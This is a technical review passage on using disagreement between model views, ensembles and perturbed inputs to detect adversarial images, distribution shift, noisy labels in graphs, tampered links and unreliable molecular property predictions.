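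A defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks and reported that their defences held up. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen. Their attacks brought accuracy substantially below the original claims in every case, and down to that of an undefended network in most. They had chosen defences that use varied strategies, so the result is not specific to defences based on disagreement. No single attack worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

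Disagreement detection is vulnerable to attackers who search for inputs that cause the same error in both representations. Such inputs may be rare in ordinary data, but an attacker needs only one. An attacker who knows both representations can adjust thousands of pixels in an image, looking for changes that mislead the classifier and keep the disagreement score low. A low rate of shared errors on a test set is therefore little evidence that such inputs don't exist.

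Finding an input that fools both views is harder when the changes that fool one do not fool the other. He et al. tested three independently developed detectors and found that inputs designed to evade one also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Combining all three increased the distortion an attack needed only from 0.11 to 0.18.

A view based on separate evidence should offer more protection. To fool a toxicity model that also uses a laboratory spectrum, an attacker might have to falsify the measurement as well as the structure. A graph made from the SMILES string offers much less protection, since any tampering with the string carries over to the graph.

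Fooling a network sometimes conflicts with keeping its predictions consistent enough to avoid detection. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared a network's prediction for an image with its predictions for six mildly altered copies. An attack that ignored this comparison fooled the network 98% of the time, and the consistency score distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attack gave high priority to consistent predictions, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but the attack fooled the network only 6% of the time.

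The attacker did better by giving consistency moderate priority. The attack still succeeded 70% of the time, and the AUROC was 0.67. Allowing changes twice as large raised success to 86% with the same AUROC. Kalita and Singh tried only this one type of adaptive attack and do not claim that the method is secure. Given the failures that Tramèr and colleagues found, even the 6% figure is best read as the result of one attack rather than a limit on what attackers can achieve.

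### Unfamiliar inputs

Two views may make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, even though nobody designed it to fool them both. Training determines how a network behaves on inputs like those it has seen, and two networks may extend the same rule to inputs where it no longer applies. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes this point about ensembles of networks that stand in for engineering simulations. Ensemble disagreement does not directly compare an input with the training data, so it reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently.

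*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a method called Detectron, which trains a classifier to disagree with the one in use. Given the classifier in use, f, and a batch of new, unlabelled inputs, Detectron trains a second classifier of the same kind, g, to fit the known data but disagree with f on the new batch. Disagreeing on many of the new inputs makes g less accurate on the known data if the new inputs resemble that data, but not if they are unfamiliar.

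In the earlier example, either size or a certain fragment separates the toxic training compounds from the harmless ones, so g can rely on size if f relies on the fragment. D-BAT uses this freedom to learn a different rule, whereas Detectron uses it to test whether the data have changed.

Up to a constant factor, the training loss is

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over known data + λ Σ d(g(x), f(x)) over new data

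Here ℓ is the usual cross-entropy, and d is low when g spreads its probability over the classes that f did not choose. With N classes,

d = −(1/(N − 1)) Σ ln gₖ(x), over all classes k except f's choice

With two classes, this is the negative natural log of the probability that g assigns to the other label. For a batch of m inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(m + 1), so that disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than classifying one more known example correctly. They train up to five classifiers in turn, each on the new inputs where the previous ones still agree with f. They then measure the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagrees with f.

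The classifiers can disagree even on familiar data, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the process on 100 held-out batches of known data and raise an alarm only if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of them. A second version uses the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction, which reflects both their disagreement and their individual uncertainty. The table gives the share of changed batches that each method detected at a 5% false alarm rate, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

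| Change in the data | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Ordinary ensemble, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected to match CIFAR-10 | 37%, 83% | 35%, 92% | 23%, 74% | 33%, 68% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 97%, 96% | 97%, 100% | 10%, 13% | 14%, 82% |
| Heart patients from different health systems | 24%, 82% | 45%, 100% | 2%, 32% | 13%, 64% |

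When the accuracy of Ginsberg and colleagues' model dropped significantly on tissue slides, the members of an ordinary ensemble still agreed with each other. Detectron, which trains classifiers to disagree, detected the change with only 10 slides. The comparison on heart patients is less direct because Detectron used decision trees there, while the ordinary ensemble used neural networks.

Detectron tests whether a batch as a whole has changed, so it can't be used to decide whether to answer a particular question. It also requires new training for each batch. Ginsberg and colleagues found that about ten training steps could be enough, and that training for too long made the classifiers disagree on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The method may also miss harmful changes if the model is so flexible that the known data barely constrain it.

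An alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method meant not to flag changes that leave the model's performance intact. It also notes that measuring disagreement between ensembles can require fine-tuning a large network.

### Is disagreement better than confidence?

The probability that most classifiers assign to their chosen class already serves as a warning signal and takes no extra computation. Kalita and Singh tested whether consistency between an image and its altered copies is a better signal. The six changes were a rotation of two degrees, slight increases in brightness and contrast, a little noise, slight blurring and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers, the share of copies that keep the original label and 1 minus the average change in confidence.

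On ordinary images, confidence identified errors better than disagreement did for every type of model. For one group of networks, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for confidence. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, where detecting errors through disagreement would be most valuable, the share of copies that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance.

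Kalita and Singh explain this through the margin, the gap between the network's two highest class scores before it converts them to probabilities. If altering an image changes the scores by a vector Δ, the label can change only if

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

For example, if the top two scores are 3 and 1, the margin is 2, and Δ must have a length of at least 1.41 to close it. Changing the first score by −1 and the second by +1 does this with exactly that length. The predictions that change are therefore mostly those with small margins, which can already be computed from the original output. Consistency adds information only if wrong predictions move further than correct ones with the same margin. On ordinary images, the size of the movement barely distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones with similar margins (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

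The same inequality can help identify when the altered copies are unnecessary. Kalita and Singh measured the largest movement for each of 1,000 unlabelled images and used the results to set a margin above which a label should rarely change. When they allowed a failure rate of 5%, 23% of new images were above that margin, and the network was right about 98.9% of them, compared with 82.6% of the rest. In the worst of 84 runs, only 0.3% of images were above the margin and changed label.

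Consistency did better when something had distorted the network's confidence. Under four kinds of image noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's, and blurring was the most useful change because it removes some of the noise. Against an attack that was not designed to evade the detector, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack had made the network more confident in its wrong answers. Movement in the network's internal representation had the highest AUROC of the three, 0.91.

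These advantages did not extend to unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, consistency identified photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.890 for confidence. The internal representation, which had detected attacks best in that comparison, scored only 0.768. A detector that works well against attacks may therefore be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar images.

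Ensembles of separately trained networks remain a strong alternative, but they require running every member in full. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares them with a single network and two kinds of ensemble that need fewer resources, and finds that full ensembles are the most accurate, the best calibrated and the best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Their advantage over other single-network methods is less consistent. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), an ensemble of five scored 99.3 out of 100 at identifying errors, against 99.2 for a single network designed to estimate its own uncertainty in one run. The single network scored 91.6 at identifying house numbers, against 84.8 for the ensemble.

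Extra runs of one network may also be more useful for improving the prediction than for measuring disagreement. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions for flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. The confidence of the average gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. Averaging made no difference for another group of models.

None of these studies compares a two-view score with an ensemble of full networks using the same amount of compute. Kalita and Singh come closest, with a low-compute ensemble of five output layers on one shared network. The ensemble's confidence identified errors better than consistency did in all 36 runs, but it was barely better than the confidence of a single output layer (0.854 against 0.851). *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) likewise reports that disagreement between output layers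 on a shared encoder appears too weak to determine how to weight them, and suggests that a fair test would use independent sources.

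## How does disagreement help to find bad labels and tampered links in graphs?

Many graphs provide evidence about each node both from its own features and from its surroundings. In a citation network, for example, a paper's words and the papers it cites both indicate its field. A graph neural network (GNN) normally combines the two kinds of evidence, but keeping them separate gives two views of the node that can contradict each other. In this section, the nodes are papers, web pages or products in one large graph, not atoms in a molecule. The network learns to classify all of them from the labels of some.

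Neighbours are most informative when linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, a property called homophily. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node. In Cora-ML, a network of 2,995 papers in seven classes, the average share is 81%, so a paper whose label differs from most of its neighbours' labels is suspicious. Finding wrong labels matters because a GNN can spread their effect to nearby nodes.

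### Comparing a node with its surroundings

*GD²* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2025) detects wrong labels by comparing two predictions for each node. The ego-view makes one prediction from the node's own features, and the structure-view makes the other from the combined representations of its neighbours. A large discrepancy between them suggests that the node's label is wrong.

Suppose someone has labelled a biology paper "physics", and its neighbours are mostly biology papers with correct labels. The ego-view can fit the wrong label by memorising this one paper's features. The structure-view depends on evidence that the paper shares with many others, whose labels shift its prediction towards biology. If the ego-view gives "physics" a probability of 0.8 and the structure-view gives it 0.1, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.275 nats, as high as for the opposed toxicity predictions used earlier.

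However, a wrong label doesn't always make the views disagree. The table shows four papers labelled "physics".

| Paper | Ego-view | Structure-view | Do the views disagree? | Does a view contradict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology paper, wrong label memorised | Physics | Biology | Yes | Yes |
| Biology paper, wrong label not memorised | Biology | Biology | No | Yes |
| Biology paper that resembles physics in both views | Physics | Physics | No | No |
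| Physics paper cited mainly by biologists | Physics | Biology | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the views with each other misses the second paper, but comparing them with the label would catch it. Neither test catches the third, because the views and the label share the same error. The first and fourth papers give the same results although only one has a wrong label, so an unusual but correctly labelled paper can cause a false alarm.

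Li and colleagues also train the two views with different supervision, which makes their predictions diverge more and wrong labels easier to detect. A disagreement penalty would have the opposite effect. They report that GD² outperformed existing methods across several datasets and kinds of label noise. This is only indirect evidence that the detector works, because performance also depends on what the method does with the labels it flags.

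*Leveraging Peer-Informed Label Consistency for Robust Graph Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, ProCon, which checks the label itself. ProCon compares each node's label with the labels of two groups of peers: nodes with similar features and adjacent nodes in the graph. It then gives less weight in training to labels it identifies as probably wrong.

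### Measuring contradictory influence

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction*, also take into account how strongly nodes influence each other. Their method, ICGNN, calculates influence from a random walk that follows links and returns to its starting node with a fixed probability at each step. If T(k, i) is the influence of node k on node i, the influence contradiction score of node i is

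ICS(i) = Σ [average T(k, i) over the labelled nodes k in class j], over all classes j except i's own label

Suppose a paper has the label "physics". Two labelled biology papers influence it by 0.06 and 0.02, and four labelled chemistry papers influence it by 0.01 each. The class averages are 0.04 and 0.01, and the score is their sum, 0.05. Averaging within each class stops a large class from dominating the score.

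Ju and colleagues set the return probability to 0.85, so a path with one more link counts for only 15% as much, and the score depends mainly on nearby nodes. They labelled only 1% of the nodes in their larger datasets, so many nodes have no labelled neighbour, but the random walk can still reach labels further away. When they replaced the random walk with direct links only, accuracy on Cora, a citation network, fell from 80.9% to 79.6%.

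To use the features as well, the method builds a second graph that links each labelled node to the five labelled nodes with the most similar representations. It calculates the same score on this graph and averages the two results. Accuracy on Cora fell to 79.4% without the score from the original links and to 79.2% without the score from the similarity graph, so each score improves accuracy. But averaging hides any disagreement between them, because scores of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same result as two scores of 0.05.

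ICGNN then fits two bell curves to the scores, much as Duan and colleagues did with losses, to estimate the probability β that a label is clean. It replaces the label with a mixture:

new label = β × given label + (1 − β) × prediction from the neighbours

If β is 0.3 for a paper labelled "physics", and the neighbours' prediction is 90% biology and 10% physics, the new label is 63% biology and 37% physics. This keeps some of the original label in case the detector is wrong. Removing the correction step lowered accuracy on Cora to 78.7%.

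Ju and colleagues tested ICGNN on six graphs in which they had randomly changed 20% of the training labels. ICGNN was 3.0 to 10.6 percentage points more accurate than a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN, but only 0.2 to 2.0 points more accurate than the best competing method. They also tested pair noise, in which all the changed labels in a class are switched to the same other class. ICGNN's lead over the best competing method had a p-value below 0.05 on three of the six graphs, with five runs per method.

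The benefit of such methods also depends on the test. With 20% random label noise on Cora, Ju and colleagues found that three earlier methods for noisy graphs (NRGNN, RTGNN and CGNN) were 6.5 to 9.7 points more accurate than a plain GCN. *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (2026) reports the opposite at the same noise rate, with 85.2% accuracy for the GCN and 80.2% to 82.2% for the other three. The GCN's accuracy was only 70.3% in Ju and colleagues' test, where 5% of the nodes had labels. Methods for noisy graphs may help more when labels are scarce.

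Other methods define a neighbourhood more broadly. *DREAM* (2026) compares each node with anchor nodes chosen by their proximity to it and by the structure of the graph. NeGPR, introduced in *Nested Graph Pseudo-Label Refinement for Noisy Label Domain Adaptation Learning*, classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, which have no links to one another. It trains a semantic branch and a topology branch, and uses consistency among neighbouring examples to limit the effect of wrong labels. It is meant for cases where the labelled graphs also differ systematically from those the model has to classify, so a disagreement could come from a wrong label or from that difference.

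### When linked nodes usually differ

In some graphs, linked nodes usually belong to different classes, a property called heterophily. Kim and colleagues include four graphs of university web pages, the same kind of data that Blum and Mitchell used for co-training. Each graph has five classes, and on average only 7% to 16% of a page's neighbours share its class.

A simple calculation shows when matching labels are evidence of a correct label. Let h be the average share of neighbours in a node's true class, and let C be the number of classes. The true label matches a share h of the neighbours. A wrong label chosen at random from the other classes matches, on average,

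(1 − h) / (C − 1)

A node's true label matches more of its neighbours than a random wrong label does only if h, the share of neighbours with the same label, is greater than 1/C, where C is the number of classes. In Cora-ML, the true label matches 81% of neighbours and a random wrong label about 3%. In the graph of web pages from Texas, the true label matches 7% and a wrong one 23%, so a detector that flags labels with few matches would tend to flag the correct ones. Kim and colleagues found that mislabelled nodes in the Washington graph also matched their neighbours more than clean ones did.

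The reversal also affects a common detection method that flags a label as suspicious if the network has a high training loss on it, meaning that the network's prediction contradicts the label. Kim and colleagues tested the method with several networks, including a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses a node's own features but not its links, and GraphSAGE, a GNN with separate weights for a node and its neighbours. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong labels, averaged over six homophilic graphs and the four graphs of web pages.

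| Network | Loss, homophilic graphs | Loss, web pages | Trained detector, homophilic graphs | Trained detector, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (own features only) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GCN | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

On the web pages, the GCN's loss performed worse than chance. The trained detectors learned from examples that Kim and colleagues had marked as correct or incorrect. A user would rarely have such examples, but the detectors' results show how much information is available. The web pages' features contained plenty, but the GCN lost much of it by blending each page with its neighbours.

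Neighbours can be informative even when homophily is low. If student pages link mainly to faculty pages, a page surrounded by faculty pages is probably a student's. A structure-view that learns this pattern could agree with the ego-view even though the neighbours have different labels. ICGNN cannot use this pattern because its fixed rule expects matching labels and always counts influence from other classes against a label.

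Ju and colleagues nevertheless found that ICGNN reached an accuracy of 44.7% on the Cornell graph, against 42.3% for the best of four other methods, all of which also use the links. In Kim and colleagues' tests, which used different labels and noise, the MLP reached 56.1% on Cornell and GraphSAGE reached 62.4%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to also test ICGNN against a network that ignores the links.

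### Plausible labelling errors

Most studies of label noise in graphs create errors at random. Real errors are often more plausible, and therefore harder to find by comparing views. The BeGIN benchmark, which Kim and colleagues built from ten graphs, includes six kinds of noise. Two depend only on a node's class: uniform noise, in which every wrong class is equally likely, and pairwise noise, in which each class has one fixed wrong label. The other four depend on the individual node:

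- Topology noise tends to replace a label with one that is common among nearby nodes.
- Feature noise favours classes whose typical features resemble the node's own.
- Confidence noise favours classes to which a trained GNN gives a high probability.
- Language-model noise uses the mistakes of GPT-4o-mini, which classified each node from its text.

In one case, GPT-4o-mini put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* in the category "Middle East" instead of "World", a mistake a person could easily make. The book's description supports the wrong label to some extent, so an ego-view may predict it without memorising anything. If readers of the book also buy books about the Middle East, the structure-view may support the wrong label too, in which case the error produces no disagreement.

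The language model's mistakes usually reduced accuracy more than random ones did. Each noisy version of the history book graph had 32% of its labels wrong. GraphSAGE classified 83.2% of the books correctly after training on clean labels, 82.4% with uniform noise and 66.5% with the language model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower when wrong labels were concentrated in a few classes. A network can learn a false rule from many similar errors, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

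An error that is hard to detect is not always harmful, though. Topology noise makes a label fit the nodes around it, but it reduced GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora-ML from 87.0% to only 80.2%, while uniform noise reduced it to 73.6%. Topology noise mostly changes labels that already differ from those of nearby nodes, so the network loses less useful information. Missing these errors may therefore reduce accuracy less than a detector's AUROC suggests.

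Kim and colleagues also compared 23 methods on the language model's mistakes. Seven methods designed for noisy graph labels ran on all ten graphs, with average accuracies of 39.7% to 55.6%. GraphSAGE, which has no special protection against label noise, averaged 59.7%, and the MLP averaged 56.3%. Much of this difference comes from the web pages. On the six homophilic graphs, the best noise-resistant method, CLNode, averaged 62.9%, compared with 61.0% for GraphSAGE and 60.5% for the GCN.

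The comparison did not include GD² or ICGNN. Ju and colleagues tested ICGNN only with uniform and pair noise, and its advantage may be smaller when errors depend on the node. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes are only a substitute for human ones, so the best test would be a graph with known human labelling errors.

### Tampered links

Disagreement can also help to find tampered links. If an attacker adds false links to a node, its structure view changes but its features stay the same, so the two views should disagree. Suppose a biology paper has four neighbours, all in biology, and an attacker links it to five physics papers. The share of its neighbours in biology falls from 100% to 44%, but its words still indicate biology. If the defender knows that links are easier to forge than text, the disagreement suggests distrusting the structure view.

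An attacker who knows that a defence compares a paper's text with its links can choose a target for which the comparison fails. If the text is already misleading, false links that support the same wrong class will make the two views agree. The attacker may also be able to change the text. Tampering before training is even harder to detect, because both views can learn from the altered data. A defence that compares views therefore needs to be tested against attacks adapted to it, like those He and colleagues used to defeat image detectors.

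Deleting links is different because it removes evidence from the structure-view without necessarily adding evidence for the wrong class, so the views may disagree without conflicting. *Dual GNNs* (2021) tests this by randomly removing links from two graphs with few labelled nodes. The dual framework improved all four GNNs it was applied to, at every level of damage. Even so, the accuracy of its GCN version on CiteSeer, another citation network, fell from 64.8% at the lowest level to 55.8% at the highest.

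Random deletion tests robustness to missing data. An attacker would choose the most damaging links, so the improvement does not show that the framework would withstand an attack.

### Do separately trained graph networks disagree?

Another way to obtain disagreement is to train several copies of one GNN from different random starting points. For images, such ensembles are a strong baseline. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested whether this also holds for graphs. The paper compared single GNNs with ensembles of five on eight datasets, including citation networks, a road network and two collections of molecules.

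The main measure was negative log-likelihood, the average cross-entropy, with probability density replacing probability when the model predicts a quantity. Lower values are better, and a model scores badly if it is confident and wrong. The ensemble did poorly on this measure on the road network, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
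|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble estimated speeds better than a constant prediction, but it had a worse likelihood because it was overconfident. The Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes speeds vary smoothly along the roads, became less certain farther from the roads with known speeds. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at roads whose speeds were in the training data.

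On the other datasets, the ensembles usually did better than a single GNN, but only slightly. In classification, they raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image tests. In tasks that involved predicting quantities, the gain was typically about 5% and at most 14%. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. When Vieira and colleagues changed the test data to make errors more common, the gain was still below 3%.

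Vieira and colleagues then examined whether the gains came from disagreement. An ensemble's uncertainty about a quantity combines the average uncertainty of its members with the variance between their predictions. They removed the variance but kept the ensemble's average prediction. On two of the three datasets they tested, the likelihood barely changed, so averaging had made the prediction slightly more accurate, but the amount of disagreement had added almost nothing.

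For classification, Vieira and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, extended to five predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rarely exceeded 0.1. They call this low disagreement epistemic collapse. The networks had found different ways to compute nearly the same function, since averaging the weights of several members generally produced a worse network than any one of them.

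#### Why graph networks agree

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way GNNs smooth predictions across links. If all members fit the same labelled nodes and their predictions change little from neighbour to neighbour, they have little room to differ elsewhere. To measure smoothness, they use the Dirichlet energy, which in the simplest case is the sum over all links of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. When every member fits the labels exactly, they prove that

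total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, and E is the lowest energy of any prediction that fits the labels. The quantity λ is small when some unlabelled nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

Take three nodes in a row, with known values of 0 and 1 at the ends and a prediction f in the middle. The energy is

f² + (1 − f)² = 0.5 + 2(f − 0.5)²

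The minimum energy, E, is 0.5, and λ is 2. If the members' average energy is at most 0.52, which is 0.02 above the minimum, the variance of their predictions for the middle node is at most 0.02/2 = 0.01, so the standard deviation is at most 0.1. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends instead of one, λ is about 0.098, so the same 0.02 above the minimum allows about 20 times as much total variance.

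The bound covers predictions for nodes, not for whole graphs, so it does not explain the small gains on molecules. It also doesn't show that ρ must be small, because the size of ρ depends on training. But it is consistent with the largest gain, 14%, which came from a heterophilic graph. Predictions on such a graph have to differ between neighbours, which leaves more room for disagreement. The Bayesian GCN's better result on the road network shows that smoothing does not prevent a GNN from giving useful uncertainty estimates.

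Low disagreement between GNNs is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right. Vieira and colleagues did not measure how well disagreement ranks errors, and small differences could still rank them well if they were consistently larger for wrong predictions. Comparing a GNN with a network that ignores the links is likely to reveal more than comparing two copies of the GNN, because the smoothing limits only the GNN. In a demonstration on a chain of 100 nodes, separately trained MLPs differed freely on the nodes between the labelled ones, while deeper GCNs barely differed.

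Ensembles are especially poor at finding errors in the training labels. Members that fit the labels closely will agree on the wrong answer at a mislabelled training node, and the smoothing can spread their agreement to neighbouring nodes.

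## Do two views of a molecule make property predictions more reliable?

Separately trained copies of one GNN often agree because they process the same graph in the same way. Molecular models can use views that differ more, such as a graph and a line of text, or a flat diagram and a three-dimensional shape. Adding a second view could improve predictions, and disagreement between the two views could show which predictions are wrong. There is much more evidence for the first benefit than for the second.

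### Atoms and bonds as two views

*Multi-View Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ma, Bian and colleagues, 2020) describes MV-GNN, an early molecular model with a penalty for disagreement between its two views. Both views come from the molecular graph, but one centres on atoms and the other on bonds, since either can determine a property. Caffeine and 6-thiocaffeine have the same bonds and differ in only one atom, yet caffeine mixes better with water and 6-thiocaffeine with fats. Acetone and propen-2-ol contain the same atoms but have different bonds and properties.

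MV-GNN makes a prediction in four steps:

1. The atom encoder repeatedly updates each atom's representation from those of its neighbours.
2. The bond encoder updates each bond from the bonds it meets at one end, then converts the results into a second set of atom representations.
3. A readout combines each set into one vector for the whole molecule, using learned weights (attention) to give some atoms more influence than others. Both views share the readout's weights.
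4. Each view makes a prediction from its own vector, and the model combines the two predictions.

If γₐ and γ_b are the predictions of the atom and bond views, the training loss is

loss = atom view's loss + bond view's loss + λ Σ (γₐ − γ_b)²

Ma, Bian and colleagues added the last term because training was unstable without it. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2.

Both views start from the same graph, share a readout, and receive the same 200 descriptors of the whole molecule, which RDKit calculates. A second version of the model also lets the two encoders exchange information at every step.

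The table compares both versions with the best of up to ten other methods on each of eleven benchmarks. The first six rows give AUROC, where higher is better, and the last five give prediction error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Predicted property | Best other method | MV-GNN | MV-GNN with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | Blocking an enzyme | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.892 |
| BBBP | Entering the brain from the blood | 0.919 | 0.938 | 0.933 |
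| Tox21 | Toxicity in 12 tests | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| ToxCast | Toxicity in 617 tests | 0.718 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| SIDER | Side effects of drugs | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.639 |
| ClinTox | Toxicity in clinical trials | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| QM7 | Atomisation energy | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| QM8 | Electronic spectra | 0.0143 | 0.0127 | 0.0124 |
| ESOL | Solubility in water | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0.779 |
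| Lipophilicity | Preference for fats over water | 0.653 | 0.599 | 0.553 |
| FreeSolv | Energy released on dissolving | 2.18 | 1.84 | 1.55 |

The version with exchange beat the best other method on every dataset, and plain MV-GNN did so on all but BACE. The tests were also fairly demanding, because Ma, Bian and colleagues split each dataset by scaffold, the core framework of a molecule, so the test molecules had scaffolds absent from training. However, they tried 200 combinations of settings on each dataset and kept the one with the best test score, which makes the results look better than they would be on new molecules.

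Letting the two views exchange information improved results on eight of the eleven datasets but made the views less independent. A designer who wants accuracy may therefore choose a model in which agreement between the views is weaker evidence that a prediction is correct.

### How much does the penalty contribute?

The benchmark results combine the effects of two encoders, a shared readout and a disagreement penalty. To separate them, Ma, Bian and colleagues removed the attention, the penalty or both on three datasets. The table gives the AUROC of each version.

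| Version | ToxCast | SIDER | ClinTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.718 | 0.644 | 0.852 |
| Penalty only | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.863 |
| Attention only | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.901 |
| Both | 0.731 | 0.652 | 0.907 |

The penalty raised AUROC in all six comparisons, but only by 0.003 to 0.011. On ClinTox, where MV-GNN's lead over other methods was largest, attention alone added 0.049 and the penalty alone added 0.011. In repeated runs of the full model on these datasets, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006, so chance could explain some of the smaller gains.

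A small effect is what one would expect, given the penalty already hidden in ordinary training. For a numerical property with true value y, let m be the average of the two predictions. Then

(γₐ − y)² + (γ_b − y)² = 2(m − y)² + ½(γₐ − γ_b)²

Together, the two prediction losses already include the squared disagreement between the predictions, with a weight of ½. A λ of 0.01 to 0.2 raises this weight to between 0.51 and 0.70. The three datasets in the ablation involve classification, where cross-entropy implicitly penalizes disagreement in a similar way.

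The benchmarks and the ablation measure how good the combined prediction is. They do not show whether predictions are more likely to be wrong for molecules on which the atom and bond views still differ.

### Adding evidence from a graph and a text

MV-GNN penalises every difference between its views and treats every label as correct. MOLAR, the model by Wang and colleagues, applies a penalty only when the views give strong, opposed evidence, and it estimates how likely each label is to be wrong.

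The graph and text branches each give every class a score. MOLAR subtracts each branch's average score, so a branch's scores add up to zero and express only a preference among classes. It then adds them:

total score = base score + graph evidence + text evidence

The base score is the same for every molecule and reflects the general tendency towards each class. A softmax converts the totals into probabilities, p, which are the model's prediction of the true class.

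Training compares the recorded label with a different set of probabilities. MOLAR learns a label-observation matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Truly toxic | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as toxic | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recorded as harmless | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the model gives a compound a 0.988 probability of being toxic, but its label is "harmless". Comparing the prediction directly with the label would give a loss of −ln 0.012 = 4.4. With the matrix, the probability of a "harmless" label is 0.1 × 0.988 + 0.8 × 0.012 = 0.108, so the loss is only 2.2. Memorising a label that contradicts strong evidence therefore reduces the loss by less.

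Without correct labels to learn from, the model could swap the two classes and adjust the matrix to match. Wang and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, for each class, the correct label is the one most likely to be recorded. The matrix is a simplification because it applies the same error rates to every molecule in a class. Some compounds interfere with laboratory tests, so errors may be concentrated among molecules with similar structures, and both branches could learn the same mistake.

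### The conflict score for one molecule

The matrix also gives the reliability of a recorded label, the probability that it matches the true class. By Bayes' rule,

ρ = (probability of this record if the label is right × p for the labelled class) / (total probability of this record)

The conflict score compares the two sets of evidence after the function tanh has limited each score to between −1 and 1. With C classes,

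c = (1/C) × max(0, −Σ tanh(graph evidence) × tanh(text evidence))

The sum runs over the classes. If the branches favour the same class overall, or one has no evidence, c is zero.

Take a compound for which the graph evidence is 1.10 for "toxic" and −1.10 for "harmless", and the text evidence is −0.69 and 0.69. On their own, these would give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for "toxic". The tanh function turns 1.10 into 0.8 and −0.69 into −0.6, so

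c = ½ × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.48

With a base score of zero, the total evidence is 0.41 for "toxic" and −0.41 for "harmless", which gives a 0.69 probability of toxicity. If the recorded label is "toxic", its reliability is

ρ = (0.9 × 0.69) / (0.9 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31) = 0.91

The penalty for this molecule is β × ρ × c, where β is a weight that the designer chooses and ρ × c = 0.91 × 0.48 = 0.44. If the recorded label is "harmless", ρ is 0.78 and ρ × c is 0.37.

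Weighting the conflict penalty by label reliability makes it strongest when the label is probably right. At least one of two opposed branches is then probably misleading, so it makes sense to reduce the conflict. If the label is probably wrong, the conflict may arise because one branch has fit the error, and forcing agreement could spread that error to the other branch.

But like the squared-difference penalty, this one pushes the less confident branch harder, whether or not that branch is wrong. In the example, with the reliability held fixed, it pushes the text evidence more than twice as hard as it pushes the graph evidence.

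The table shows the two scores when the recorded label is "harmless". The first two columns give the probability of "toxic" based on each branch's evidence alone.

| Graph | Text | Combined | Conflict c | Reliability of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
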